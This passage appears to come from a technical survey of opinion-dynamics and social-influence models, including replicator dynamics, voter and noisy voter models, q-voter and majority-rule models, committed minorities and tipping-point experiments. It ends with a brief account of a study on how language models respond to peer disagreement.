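Sandholm starts from a "revision protocol", which specifies the rate r_ij at which a revising agent switches from alternative i to alternative j. These rates may depend on the current shares and on how well each alternative pays. The share of i then changes by the flow in minus the flow out:

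dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j · r_ji − x_i · Σ_j r_ij

If an agent's new choice doesn't depend on its old one, this becomes dx_i/dt = p_i(x) − x_i, as before. For the power response with f = 2 and equal private values, alternative i grows whenever its share is larger than the sum of the squared shares. This sum is the probability that two random agents prefer the same alternative. With shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, it is 0.345, so the second alternative also grows at first, as the third shrinks, and then loses share to the first.

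So far agents have looked only at how many others choose each alternative, but they may also look at how well those others are doing. Suppose a revising agent picks another agent at random and compares payoffs. If the other earns more, the agent copies its choice with a probability equal to the difference in payoffs, with payoffs scaled so that this difference never exceeds 1. The rate is r_ij = x_j · (F_j − F_i) if j pays more than i, and zero otherwise, where F_i is the payoff of alternative i.

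For any pair of alternatives, agents switch only towards the one that pays more. The net flow from j to i is therefore x_i · x_j · (F_i − F_j), with a negative value meaning a flow the other way. Adding up over all j gives

dx_i/dt = x_i · (F_i − F̄)

where F̄ is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 and which biologists use for types that reproduce in proportion to their fitness. If A pays 0.8, B pays 0.5 and 60% choose A, the average payoff is 0.68 and the share of A grows at the rate 0.6 × 0.12 = 0.072.

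The physicist Dirk Helbing published this imitation rule in 1992. Other rules lead to the same equation. *Riemannian game dynamics* (2016) lists three, including one in which agents look for someone to copy when they are dissatisfied with their own payoff. Fontanari (2024) proves in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* that the equation also holds when agents compare their payoffs from a single encounter instead of their average payoffs.

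The outcome can depend, though, on whether the chance of copying is proportional to the difference in earnings. Suppose two agents who meet each earn 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If a share x of the population chooses A, those agents earn 2x on average and the others earn 1 − x, so under the replicator equation A spreads from any share above 1/3. In *Analysis of these models*, agents play the same game but copy anyone who earned more in a single encounter, however small the difference. A then spreads only from shares above 0.382. If 35% of a large population choose A at the start, A takes over under the proportional rule but dies out under the other, even though everyone earns more when all choose A than when all choose B.

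Imitating payoffs can also produce the same path of shares as conformity. If each alternative's payoff equals its share, as when people gain from using the same messaging service as others, the replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1). This is also the mean equation of Llabrés and colleagues for α = 2 and α = 3, so in a large population we could not tell from the path of the shares alone which rule the agents follow.

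### Pair approximation for sparse networks

The mean equation assumes that the people an agent sees are a fair sample of the population. In a sparse network, where each agent is linked to only a few others, neighbours influence each other repeatedly and so tend to agree. An agent choosing B then sees a smaller share of people choosing A than there is in the population.

Pair approximation corrects for this by tracking both the share of A and how often linked agents disagree. *Binary-state dynamics on complex networks* (Gleeson, 2012) explains the method's main assumption, that the choices of an agent's neighbours are independent of one another once we know the agent's own choice.

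If 100 agents have four neighbours each, there are 200 links. If 60 agents again choose A and the choices are mixed at random, 96 links join agents who disagree. If only 60 links do, an agent's neighbours are more likely to share its choice. The 40 agents choosing B have 40 × 4 = 160 neighbours, counted separately for each agent, and 60 of these choose A. A neighbour of an agent choosing B therefore chooses A with probability 60/160 = 0.375 instead of 0.6. For a neighbour of an agent choosing A, the probability is 180/240 = 0.75.

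With f = 2, the share of A grows at a rate of 0.092 when everyone sees everyone. If each agent saw four random members of the population, the rate would be only 0.029, because small samples often have a majority for B. Allowing for agreement between neighbours reduces the rate further, to 0.020.

A second equation tracks the number of disagreeing links. If an agent switches from B to A and m of its four neighbours choose A, it stops disagreeing with those m and starts disagreeing with the other 4 − m. When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the method needs separate equations for each number. With up to 50 neighbours, it needs 151 equations. Gleeson describes a more accurate method that tracks each agent together with all its neighbours, which needs 2,652.

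*The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence* (2021) notes that all these approximations agree in very large networks where each agent has many neighbours. In sparse networks, they can predict different kinds of outcome. Schweitzer and Behera applied pair approximation to agents with four neighbours each in *Nonlinear Voter Models* and found a regime of "correlated coexistence", in which both alternatives survive and neighbours tend to agree. Simulations confirmed this. *Neighborhood approximations for non-linear voter models* (2016) reports that, for agents arranged in a line, a simpler approximation did about as well as pair approximation when agents favoured the majority, but not when they favoured the minority.

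Pair approximation has limits too. Its independence assumption fails if an agent's neighbours are also linked to each other, as friends often are, and it cannot describe large blocks of agents who agree. Because of such blocks, a stronger tendency to follow the majority can delay consensus, although the mean equation implies that it always brings consensus sooner. In the simulations of *Convergence to global consensus in opinion dynamics under a nonlinear voter model* (2010), agents on lattices and other networks used the power response and reached consensus fastest at a moderate exponent. At very high exponents, blocks of agreeing agents formed but did not merge easily.

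### Very long times

Kurtz's theorem holds over any fixed length of time, but not indefinitely. In a finite population, a long enough run of chance revisions can move the share away from any stable point, and if f is between 0 and 1, such a run can end in consensus, which the agents then never leave. The expected time to consensus depends very strongly on N. With f = 0.5 and an even start, the master equation gives about 340 revisions per agent for a population of 20 and about 10^14 for a population of 100. The lasting division that the mean equation predicts is therefore effectively permanent in the larger population, but may not be in a group as small as a committee.

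*Analysis of these models* describes such a wait in a population of 30 agents. An agent choosing A earns 3 when it meets an agent choosing B, who earns 1. Two agents choosing A earn nothing, and two choosing B earn 2 each. A revising agent looks at another agent at random and copies its choice if that agent earned more. With a probability of one in ten billion, the revising agent chooses at random instead. At the start, 28 of the 30 agents choose A.

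As the mean equation predicts, the group approaches an even split, which takes about 390 revisions. It stays near that split until about ten million revisions have passed. After more than ten billion, it is most likely to be in consensus on A. Imitation alone cannot eliminate A, because the last agent choosing A meets only agents choosing B and so always earns the most. But imitation can eliminate B by chance, and the group then stays with A until an agent chooses B at random. With 50 agents and the same rate of random choice, B is eliminated so much more rarely that the group no longer spends most of its time in consensus on A.

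## Copying one other agent at random

When agents copy one other agent at random, f is exactly 1 and the shares change only by chance. This is the voter model, one of the few models of influence that mathematicians can solve almost completely. Sood, Antal and Redner (2007) apply it to any network in *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* by letting each revising agent copy a random neighbour. A round here means N revisions.

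### The win probability

When 60 of 100 agents choose A, the number choosing A rises if the revising agent chooses B and copies an agent choosing A, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. It falls with the same probability, when an agent choosing A copies one choosing B. At any share x, both probabilities are x(1 − x), so a revision doesn't change the share on average. The average share of A across many runs therefore stays at 0.6, although the share in any single run fluctuates.

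A run can stop only at consensus, when all agents prefer the same alternative, and a finite population eventually reaches consensus by chance. If A wins with probability w, its average final share is w × 1 + (1 − w) × 0 = w. This average is still equal to A's initial share, so w = 0.6.

Under random copying, a 60% majority wins 60% of the time whatever the size of the population, and an alternative with a single supporter among 100 agents has a 1% chance of winning. With f = 2, a 60% majority is more likely to win in a larger population.

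### The time to consensus

Let T(x) be the average number of rounds until consensus. One revision takes 1/N of a round and moves the share up or down by 1/N with probability x(1 − x) each, so

T(x) = 1/N + x(1 − x) · [T(x + 1/N) + T(x − 1/N)] + [1 − 2x(1 − x)] · T(x)

Collecting the terms in T gives

x(1 − x) · [T(x + 1/N) − 2T(x) + T(x − 1/N)] = −1/N

In a large population, the expression in square brackets is close to the second derivative of T divided by N². The equation becomes T''(x) = −N/(x(1 − x)), which is the same as −N(1/x + 1/(1 − x)). Integrating twice, with T equal to zero at both ends, gives

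T(x) = −N[x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x)]

If 60 of 100 agents start out preferring A, the average time until all agree is about 67 rounds, or 6,700 revisions. Sood and colleagues also derive a separate average for each winner, which here is 61 rounds if A wins and 77 if B does. Single runs vary a lot, and about 3% are still divided after 200 rounds.

Because the time to reach agreement is proportional to N, large populations take extremely long to agree. If 10,000 people each reconsidered once a month, they would need about 560 years on average. Their shares would stay close to the initial ones for any period that matters to them. With f = 2, by contrast, a 60% majority would come close to consensus within a few months.

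### Tracing choices back to their source

We can reach the same results without equations by tracing choices back in time. Suppose Ann chooses A today. She took that choice from the person she last copied, say Ben. Ben took it from the person he had last copied before Ann copied him. The trail continues until it reaches someone who held A at the start. Each step goes to a random neighbour, so the trail is a random walk.

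If two trails reach the same agent at the same moment, they are identical at all earlier times, since that agent had only one choice at that moment. *Interacting Particle Systems on Random Graphs* (2024) illustrates this with a diagram in which arrows mark the copying events. Walkers start from every agent at the latest time, follow the arrows backwards and merge when they meet. Mathematicians call these coalescing random walks. Once all the trails lead back to one agent at the start, everyone holds that agent's initial choice.

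On a complete network, each of the 100 agents is equally likely to be the source of the preference that everyone ends up sharing. Since 60 of them started with A, A wins with probability 0.6, just as it would if one agent were drawn at random and everyone were given that agent's initial preference.

The walks also give the time. Suppose k separate trails remain. Going back one more revision merges two of them if the reviser and the agent it copies are both among the k agents on the trails, which has probability k(k − 1)/(N(N − 1)). The average wait for a merger is therefore N(N − 1)/(k(k − 1)) revisions. Summing these waits from k = N down to k = 2 gives exactly (N − 1)², a figure that also appears in *Solution of the multi-state voter model and application to strong neutrals* (2015).

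For 100 agents, that is 9,801 revisions, or 98 rounds. About half of that time passes after only two trails remain. *Interacting particle systems as stochastic social dynamics* (2013) explains that if all the agents start with different choices, the time to consensus has the same probability distribution as the time for the trails to merge. The running example takes only 67 rounds because agents can agree before they share a source. For example, if three trails remain and all lead to agents who started with A, the group has already reached consensus.

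### When some agents have more contacts

On networks where agents have different numbers of neighbours, the plain share of A no longer stays constant on average. Suppose Ann has ten neighbours, Ben has two, and they are linked but disagree. At each revision, Ann copies Ben with probability 1/N × 1/10, and Ben copies Ann with probability 1/N × 1/2, so Ben is five times as likely to switch. If we weight each agent by its number of neighbours, Ann's choice counts five times as much as Ben's, and the expected changes in the weighted share cancel out. The weighted share of A therefore stays constant on average and equals the probability that A wins.

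Copying a random neighbour can favour the minority if its members have more neighbours. If the 60 agents choosing A have four neighbours each and the 40 choosing B have ten, A has a weight of 240 out of 640, so it wins with probability 0.375. If agents are otherwise linked at random, Sood and colleagues' equations imply that the average share of A drops from 60% to 46% in one round and then settles at 37.5%.

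The result reverses if we first pick the agent to be copied and then have a random neighbour adopt its choice. Biologists call this the invasion process. Ann is now more likely than Ben to adopt the other's choice, because Ben picks her half the time when he acts, while she picks him only a tenth of the time when she acts. The constant quantity now weights each agent by one divided by its number of neighbours. In the example, A has a total weight of 60/4 = 15 and B has 40/10 = 4, so A wins with probability 0.79.

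The two versions differ most in a star, where one central agent is linked to 99 others who are linked only to it. If the centre starts with A and everyone else with B, A wins half the time when the copier is chosen first, but only about once in 9,800 runs when the copied agent is chosen first. Starnini and colleagues state in their review that the plain share is constant on average in this second version, but the star is a counterexample, because the first revision raises the number choosing A with probability 0.01 and lowers it with probability 0.99.

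When applying the model, it therefore matters whether people seek out others' views or push their own, but only if some people have more contacts than others. If we instead pick a link at random and let one of its two agents, also chosen at random, copy the other, the plain share is constant on any network, and A wins with probability 0.6 in the example.

Well-connected agents also speed up consensus when the copier is chosen first. The formula for T still applies, but with the weighted share in place of x, and with N multiplied by the square of the average number of neighbours and divided by the average of the squared number of neighbours. Sood and Redner derived this in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* for networks where connected agents' numbers of neighbours are uncorrelated, and their simulations agreed with it. In one run that Sood and colleagues report, 200,000 agents with very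 unequal numbers of neighbours reached consensus after 1,742 rounds, whereas a complete network of that size takes about 139,000 on average from an even split.

### Lines, grids and three dimensions

On a lattice, agents copy only their neighbors. Tracing a choice back through the agents it was copied from gives a random walk, and the number of dimensions determines whether two such walks are certain to meet. On an infinite lattice with one or two dimensions, they are, so the choices of any two agents eventually share a source and blocks of agreement grow without limit.

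In three dimensions, random walks that start at neighbouring points have only about a 34% chance of ever meeting, so both alternatives survive. If 60% of the agents start with A and the choices are mixed at random, neighbours disagree with probability 0.48 at first. This probability then falls and levels off at about 0.66 × 0.48 = 0.32.

Agents on any finite lattice eventually reach consensus, but the time this takes grows with N² in one dimension, N ln N in two and N in three, where N is the number of agents. Increasing the population from 1,000 to 10,000 multiplies the time by about 100 on a line, 13 on a square grid and 10 in three dimensions. Starnini and colleagues explain that in two dimensions, the boundaries between blocks of agreeing agents become rougher until the blocks fall apart, whereas blocks shrink steadily in models where agents align with the local majority.

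### Spontaneous switching and Kirman's ants

Ants with two identical food sources tend to concentrate on one for a while and then turn to the other. *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) explains this by combining random copying with spontaneous switching, and notes that people choosing between restaurants behave similarly. Physicists call the same process the noisy voter model.

Suppose each agent copies once per round on average and also switches spontaneously at a rate ε per round. If n agents choose A, the rates at which this number rises and falls are

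rise: (N − n) · (ε + n/N) and fall: n · (ε + (N − n)/N)

No state is permanent any more, but the proportion of time at each n settles down to some P(n). In the long run, the population must go from n to n + 1 as often as it comes back, so P(n) times the rate of a rise at n equals P(n + 1) times the rate of a fall at n + 1. With α = εN, this gives

P(n + 1)/P(n) = (N − n)(n + α) / [(n + 1)(N − n − 1 + α)]

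If α = 1, the ratio is 1 for every n, and the population spends equal time at every number from 0 to N. If α is below 1, the ratio is less than 1 in the lower half and greater than 1 in the upper half, so P has a peak at each consensus. If α is above 1, the pattern reverses and P has a single peak at an even split. In a large population, the density of the share is proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(α − 1)

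which statisticians call a symmetric Beta distribution.

The two peaks therefore turn into one at the critical rate, ε = 1/N, when there is one spontaneous switch per round in the whole population. With 100 agents, at least 90% agree about four fifths of the time at a tenth of the critical rate, about a fifth of the time at the critical rate, and almost never at ten times that rate.

Papers scale the rates differently. Here, an agent's copying rate doesn't depend on population size, which matches *The noisy voter model on complex networks* (Carro, Toral and San Miguel, 2016) when its copying rate is set to 1. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) gives the critical condition as ε = μ, where μ is the strength of recruitment and corresponds to 1/N here. If an agent acting spontaneously picks A or B at random instead of always switching, half of its picks change nothing,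 so the critical rate doubles from 1/N to 2/N.

Carro and colleagues found that the critical rate is higher when some agents have more contacts than others. Such a network can therefore keep swinging between near-consensus on A and near-consensus on B when a complete network of the same size would hover around an even split.

Moran and colleagues calculated that a colony typically takes 1/(2ε) rounds to move from one food source to the other, or 500 rounds at ε = 0.001, regardless of how strongly ants recruit one another. The mean equation suggests why. Copying leaves the average share unchanged, so only spontaneous switching moves it back towards one half, and the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−2εt). One ant that leaves on its own can lead the whole colony to move, so a sudden mass switch need not have an outside cause. Economists have used the model for swings in financial markets for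 the same reason.

### Committed agents

Committed agents, who never change their choice, have much the same effect as spontaneous switching. In the ratio P(n + 1)/P(n), α has the same effect as adding α agents who always choose A and another α who always choose B. One committed agent on each side therefore makes every division of the free agents equally likely. *Binary dynamics on star networks under external perturbations* (2015) notes that on complete networks the transition occurs at exactly this point, whatever the population's size.

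Now suppose the numbers differ, with z_A agents committed to A, z_B committed to B, and S free agents. If y is the share of A among the free agents, A's share of everyone they might copy is (z_A + Sy)/(S + z_A + z_B). The mean equation is therefore

dy/dt = [z_A − (z_A + z_B) · y] / (S + z_A + z_B)

Whatever the free agents chose at the start, the share of them choosing A settles at an average of z_A/(z_A + z_B), where z_A and z_B are the numbers of agents committed to A and B. Tracing a free agent's choice back through the agents it was copied from gives the same answer, because the trail stops at a committed agent and is equally likely to reach any of them. With two agents committed to A, one committed to B and 1,000 free agents, two thirds of the free agents choose A on average, though it takes several hundred rounds to get near that average.

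But when so few agents are committed, the share at any particular moment can be far from the average. *A voter model on networks and multivariate beta distribution* (Mori, Hisakado and Nakayama, 2018) shows that the long-run share in a large population follows a Beta distribution whose two parameters are the numbers of agents committed to each alternative. With two agents committed to A and one to B, the share y of free agents that prefer A has density 2y, so B has a majority of the free agents a quarter of the time.

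| Committed to A | Committed to B | Average share of A among 1,000 free agents | Standard deviation, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 24 |
| 20 | 10 | 2/3 | 9 |
| 200 | 100 | 2/3 | 3 |

Mobilia, Petersen and Redner (2007), in *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model*, found that with equal numbers of committed agents on each side, the width of the distribution is inversely proportional to the square root of their total number and hardly depends on the size of the population. They also simulated complete networks of 1,000 voters, 180 of them committed, with splits ranging from 90 against 90 to 162 against 18. In every case the whole population's average lead matched the lead among the committed.

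If only one side has committed agents, everyone eventually comes to prefer that side's alternative. One agent committed to A among 1,000 is enough, but the average share preferring B takes about 700 rounds to halve. Under random copying, each additional committed agent raises the chance of copying a committed agent by the same amount, whereas among conformists a committed minority may have to reach a critical size before it can win over the rest. If both sides have committed agents, consensus is impossible, which is one reason researchers have compared such models with election results.

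### More than two alternatives

With more than two alternatives, each still wins with a probability equal to its initial share. For A, we can treat all the others as a single alternative, "not A", because an agent copying at random picks a supporter of A with the same probability however the rest are divided. If 40% start with A, 35% with B and 25% with C, A leads but loses 60% of the time. In the running example, splitting B's 40 supporters between two similar alternatives leaves A's chance of winning at 60%.

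This grouping fails for conformists. With f = 2, a group of 40 has a weight of 40² = 1,600, but two groups of 20 have a combined weight of 800, so splitting B's supporters would help A.

Extra alternatives delay consensus surprisingly little. Starnini, Baronchelli and Pastor-Satorras (2012), in *Ordering dynamics of the multi-state voter model*, derive an average time on a complete network of

T = −N Σ_i (1 − x_i) ln(1 − x_i)

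For 100 agents, this gives 69 rounds with two equally popular alternatives, 81 with three and 95 with ten. Even if everyone starts with a different choice, a large population needs about 1.44 times as long as it would from an even split between two. Most alternatives disappear early. Their formula for the number still in use implies that 100 agents with 100 different choices have about 50 left after one round and nine after ten. The agents spend most of the remaining time deciding among the last few.

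Committed agents keep several alternatives in the population indefinitely. According to *Local and global ordering dynamics in multi-state voter models* (2022), one committed agent for each alternative makes every possible division of the free agents equally likely on a complete network, just as with two alternatives. With three alternatives and a large population, each alternative averages a third of the free agents, but at any given moment there is a 75% chance that one has an absolute majority.

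## Following majorities and tipping points

A small lead tends to grow when agents follow the majority of several others instead of copying one at random. In the simplest such model, majority rule, the population splits at random into groups of three. Everyone in a group adopts the alternative that at least two of its members chose, and then new groups form.

A group ends up with A if all three members chose A, which has probability x³, or if exactly two did, which has probability 3x²(1 − x). The share after one round is therefore

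p(x) = x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

Starting from 0.60, the share of A rises to 0.648 after one round, 0.716 after two, and 0.998 after six. The curve has a slope of 1.5 at an even split, so a small lead grows by half in each round. In groups of five, a small lead grows by about 88% per round.

In one model, agents revise one at a time, and each adopts the majority preference of three others chosen at random. If x is the share of the population that prefers one alternative, the response function p(x) is the probability that at least two of the three prefer it, and the mean equation is dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1). Starnini and colleagues report that, for groups of odd size, the time to consensus grows only with ln N, where N is the population size, whereas under random copying it grows with N.

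Majority rule can still leave a population divided if agents listen less to outsiders. Krapivsky and Redner studied agents in two classes. Groups of three from a single class follow their majority as usual, but mixed groups do so only with probability ε. According to Starnini and colleagues, if ε is below 1/9, the classes can continue to favor opposite alternatives for a time that grows exponentially with the population size. With two equal classes and ε = 0.05, the mean equations have a stable state in which about 94% of one class and 6% of the other choose A.

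### When ties favour the status quo

Groups of even size can tie. Galam, in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*, assumes that a tied group keeps things as they are, because people want a reason to prefer the unknown to the known. If A is a reform and people meet in groups of four, the reform needs at least three supporters to win a group:

p(x) = x⁴ + 4x³(1 − x) = 4x³ − 3x⁴

The threshold is the share at which p(x) = x. Two solutions are 0 and 1, and dividing out their factors leaves 3x² − x − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.77. A reform that starts with 70% support is below the threshold and therefore loses. Its support falls to 65% after one round, then to 57%, 42%, 20% and 3%.

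The opponents of the reform, by contrast, need only 23% at the start. *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes this as the tipping point at 50% splitting into two, one on either side. Ties can also favor a new option. In a model of fashion by Galam and Vignes, a tied group picks the novelty, so in groups of four a novelty would need only 23% at the start.

The threshold depends on group size. It is 50% for all odd sizes and 65% for groups of six. In pairs, the reform loses unless everyone supports it from the start. Galam also mixes the sizes, putting 20% of people in groups of each size from one to four, 10% in groups of five, and 10% in groups of six. The reform then needs initial support of about 74% to win, and initial support of 70% disappears in eleven rounds.

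Galam offers this as a reason public debate seems to hurt reforms, and cites France's narrow approval of the Maastricht treaty and Ireland's rejection of the Nice treaty. These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because Galam did not measure how large people's discussion groups were or how they settled ties, and both strongly affect the threshold. Galam's later review, *Sociophysics* (2008), notes that the threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, depending on the mix of group sizes. If groups of four settle ties by tossing a coin, their formula becomes 3x² − 2x³, the same as for groups of three, and the bias disappears. Larger groups also weaken the bias, because they tie less often. In *Percolation and Galam Theory of Minority Opinion Spreading*, where groups form as clusters on a lattice, a reform could pass once the clusters were large enough.

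### Following only unanimous groups

In Asch's experiments, a single dissenter was enough to free most subjects from the majority's influence. In the q-voter model, which formalizes this effect, a revising agent looks at q others picked at random and adopts their choice if they all agree. Otherwise it keeps its own choice, except that in the original version it switches with a small fixed probability.

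The Sznajd model, from 2000, also requires unanimity. Agents stand in a line, and two adjacent agents who agree pass their choice on to their neighbours, while a pair that disagrees has no influence. The model differs from the q-voter model mainly in that the influential agents must be next to each other, rather than a random sample of the agents the reviser can see.

In a complete network, a q-voter choosing B switches with probability x^q, and one choosing A switches with probability (1 − x)^q. Llabrés and colleagues analysed this rule, with α = q. Under this rule, q = 2 and q = 3 have the same mean equation, which also applies to agents who follow the majority of three others.

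Plotted against A's initial share, the win probability under random copying is a straight line. For q-voters with q above 1, it is an S-curve, which gets steeper at one half as the population grows. With 100 agents, the master equation gives these values:

| Rule | Win probability of A from 51% | Win probability of A from 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Random copying | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| q = 2 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
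| q = 3 | 0.61 | above 0.99 |

The cases q = 2 and q = 3 share the same mean equation, but the majority wins more reliably with q = 3 because agents switch less often and chance is less likely to reverse the majority's lead.

### Independence and abrupt change

Without independence, q-voters (with q above 1) always move towards consensus. Nyczka, Sznajd-Weron and Cisło (2012), in *Phase transitions in the q-voter model with two types of stochastic driving*, let each revising agent act independently with some probability, here called a. It then picks A or B with equal chance, and otherwise it follows the q-voter rule. The mean equation becomes

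dx/dt = (1 − a) · [(1 − x)x^q − x(1 − x)^q] + a · (1/2 − x)

To find out when an even split is stable, let x = 1/2 + d with a small d. The expression in square brackets is then approximately d(q − 1)/2^(q−1), and the last term is −ad. The departure d therefore grows at the rate

(1 − a)(q − 1)/2^(q−1) − a

The even split becomes stable when this rate turns negative, which happens once a exceeds

a* = (q − 1)/(q − 1 + 2^(q−1))

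The level of independence needed to cancel conformity is 1/3 for groups of q = 2 or q = 3 agents, 1/5 for q = 5 and about 0.086 for q = 7. It falls because larger groups are less often unanimous, so agents conform less often.

For q = 2 and q = 3, the majority shrinks gradually as independence increases, which physicists call a continuous transition. The majority settles at 94% when a = 0.1, 85% when a = 0.2 and 69% when a = 0.3, and it disappears at a = 1/3.

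With q = 7, the majority disappears abruptly. As a rises from zero, the majority shrinks to about 82% at a = 0.123, and any further increase splits the population evenly. If a then falls, the even split persists until a drops below 0.086, when one side jumps to about 93%. Between these two values, the outcome depends on the population's past, a dependence physicists call hysteresis. At a = 0.1, for example, a population that starts with 60% choosing A moves to an even split, but one that starts with 70% moves to 91%.

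A large majority can persist in this range because it produces many unanimous groups. When 90% of the population prefers A, seven random agents all prefer A about 48% of the time, but at an even split seven agents all agree less than 2% of the time. Nyczka and colleagues found that the change is continuous up to q = 5 and abrupt for larger q. When they expanded the equation further around an even split, the next term contained the factor q − 5. If q is below 5, this term slows the growth of a lead as the lead gets larger, so a small majority can be stable. If q is above 5, the term speeds up the growth, so the population moves on to a large majority.

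In a simulation of 200 agents with q = 7 and a = 0.111, chance moved the population back and forth among a majority for A, a majority for B and an even split.

Anticonformity has a different effect. Suppose that a revising agent sometimes does the opposite of a unanimous group, instead of acting independently. An even split then becomes stable when the probability of anticonformity reaches (q − 1)/(2q), which rises from 25% for q = 2 to 43% for q = 7. Because anticonformists in this model also respond only to unanimous groups, a larger q makes both conformity and anticonformity rarer. The change from a majority to an even split is continuous for every q.

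### Who is independent, and when

In the models so far, every agent is sometimes independent. A population in which some agents are always independent and the rest never are can behave very differently, even if average independence is the same. For q-voters, a similar calculation shows that the critical proportion of independent agents in such a population is (q − 1)/q.

| q | All agents sometimes independent: critical probability | Some agents always independent: critical proportion |
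|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 80% |
| 7 | 9% | 86% |

When every agent sometimes acts independently, any agent that has adopted the majority's choice may later abandon it on a coin toss. If only some agents ever act independently, the rest keep the choice they have adopted until they meet a group that unanimously prefers the other. Starnini and colleagues add that, with two alternatives, abrupt transitions cannot occur when the same agents are always the independent ones.

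In the framework of Jędrzejewski and Mendes, agents may follow either of two rules. Each rule gives a probability that an agent choosing B switches to A and a probability that an agent choosing A switches to B. If the sum of these probabilities is the same for both rules at every share, fixed and varying differences between agents lead to the same path. Only the average tendency to follow each rule then matters, and the shares cannot swing back and forth.

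The sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 for independence. For q-voters it is x^q + (1 − x)^q, which equals 1/64 at an even split when q = 7, so the condition fails. The condition holds for agents who follow the majority of three random others, because they choose A with probability p(x) and B with probability 1 − p(x), whatever they chose before. An even split among them becomes stable at one third independence in both kinds of population. If the condition fails, fixed differences can lead to other final shares or to lasting swings, as in the mixtures of conformity and anticonformity described earlier. The result assumes a well-mixed population, and the two kinds of population could still differ on networks even where the condition holds.

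### Committed minorities

A single committed agent can eventually win over a population of agents who copy randomly chosen others, but agents who follow majorities can resist a larger committed minority.

Suppose a proportion c of the population is committed to A, everyone else starts with B, and each free agent follows the majority of three random others. Once the share stops changing, it satisfies

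x = c + (1 − c)(3x² − 2x³)

Consensus on A, x = 1, is always a solution. Any other solution must satisfy 2(1 − c)x² − (1 − c)x + c = 0, which has real solutions only if c is at most 1/9. With 10% of agents committed to A, the share of A stalls at about 17%, including the committed agents. With 12%, the share keeps growing until everyone chooses A.

*Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) found a similar threshold of about 10% in a version of the naming game, a model of how a population agrees on a word. Each agent knows the name A, the name B or both. At each step, a random speaker says one of the names it knows to a random listener. If the listener already knows that name, both keep only that name. Otherwise, the listener learns it.

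When the committed minority is just under the threshold, about 65% of the population still uses only B in the long run. Just above it, everyone ends up using A. In a finite population everyone eventually adopts A, but the time this takes grows exponentially with N below the threshold and only with ln N above it. In practice, a committed minority of 8% therefore can't convert a large population.

Xie and colleagues assume that everyone can meet everyone else, that uncommitted agents all start with B and have no private preference for it, and that committed agents never switch. They also simulated sparse random networks, where the threshold was slightly lower. The threshold also depends on how agents update their names. It drops to about 7% in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015), where only the listener changes its names after an exchange. *The Emergence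 of Consensus* (2017) reports thresholds between 10% and 40% when agents are committed to different degrees.

The size a committed minority needs to tip the population also depends on its opposition. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) finds that a smaller minority is enough when the uncommitted agents start with many different names. A second committed group can block the first. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2012) studied groups committed to opposite alternatives in *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*. For some combinations of group sizes, the population has two stable states and its starting point determines which one it reaches. For all other combinations, it has only one. Under the majority-of-three rule, an even split becomes stable if each side's committed agents make up more than a sixth of the population.

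### An experiment on tipping

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested for a threshold in groups of people. They recruited 194 subjects online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Subjects saw only their own and their partners' choices and did not know how large their group was.

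Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a new name. Each of the five trials had one group with less than 25% confederates and one with at least 25%. In the groups with smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the subjects used the new name at the end. Most subjects adopted it in all five groups with larger minorities, including between 72% and 100% of them where the minority was 25% to 27%, and everyone where it was 31%. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

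The largest minority that failed made up 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded made up 25%. This is good evidence that this game has a tipping point, but ten groups are too few to locate it precisely. The 10% threshold from the naming game does not fit these results.

Centola and colleagues explain their threshold with a model in which people remember their recent partners' choices and pick the name that would have earned them the most. From the subjects' behaviour, they estimated a memory length of 9 to 13 interactions. With a memory length of 12, the model predicts a threshold of 24.3% in large populations. The close match to the observed threshold is weaker support for the model than a prediction made in advance, because they estimated memory length from the same experiment.

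Memory could still account for most of the gap between 10% and 25%. In the naming game, an agent that knows both names drops one of them as soon as it hears the other. Someone who remembers twelve choices needs to hear the new name several times before it becomes the better option. Considering more choices also raises the threshold in the majority calculation above. The threshold is 11% if agents follow the majority of three observed choices, 16.5% for five, and about 24% for twelve, with ties decided by a coin toss.

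Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% threshold is not universal. Their subjects had no attachment to the established name and had a strong financial incentive to match their partners. When the researchers gave the agents in their model a bias towards the established name, the threshold rose only slightly. Real norms may be harder to change. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* points out that moving first often puts people at a disadvantage, even when they agree that a change would be good. Centola and colleagues also supplied the committed minority themselves. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021) notes that few researchers have tried to explain how such a minority forms.

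People may also do more than follow the majority they remember. *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* describes an online experiment in which 148 participants in 20 small groups repeatedly chose between two alternatives, after seeing what proportion of the others had chosen each in the previous round. Models produced unrealistic individual decisions when they left out inertia (a tendency to repeat one's own last choice) and trend-seeking (a tendency to favour an alternative that is gaining support). Two people who see the same share may therefore respond differently if one sees it rising and the other sees it falling.

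### Mixed populations of language models

Large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can also take part in such games, and they differ in how they respond to majorities. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked models yes-or-no questions and told them how many of their peers disagreed. The models' tendency to switch answers followed an S-shaped curve as disagreement rose, but Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, needed more than 70% disagreement to switch, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini switched when only a minority disagreed.

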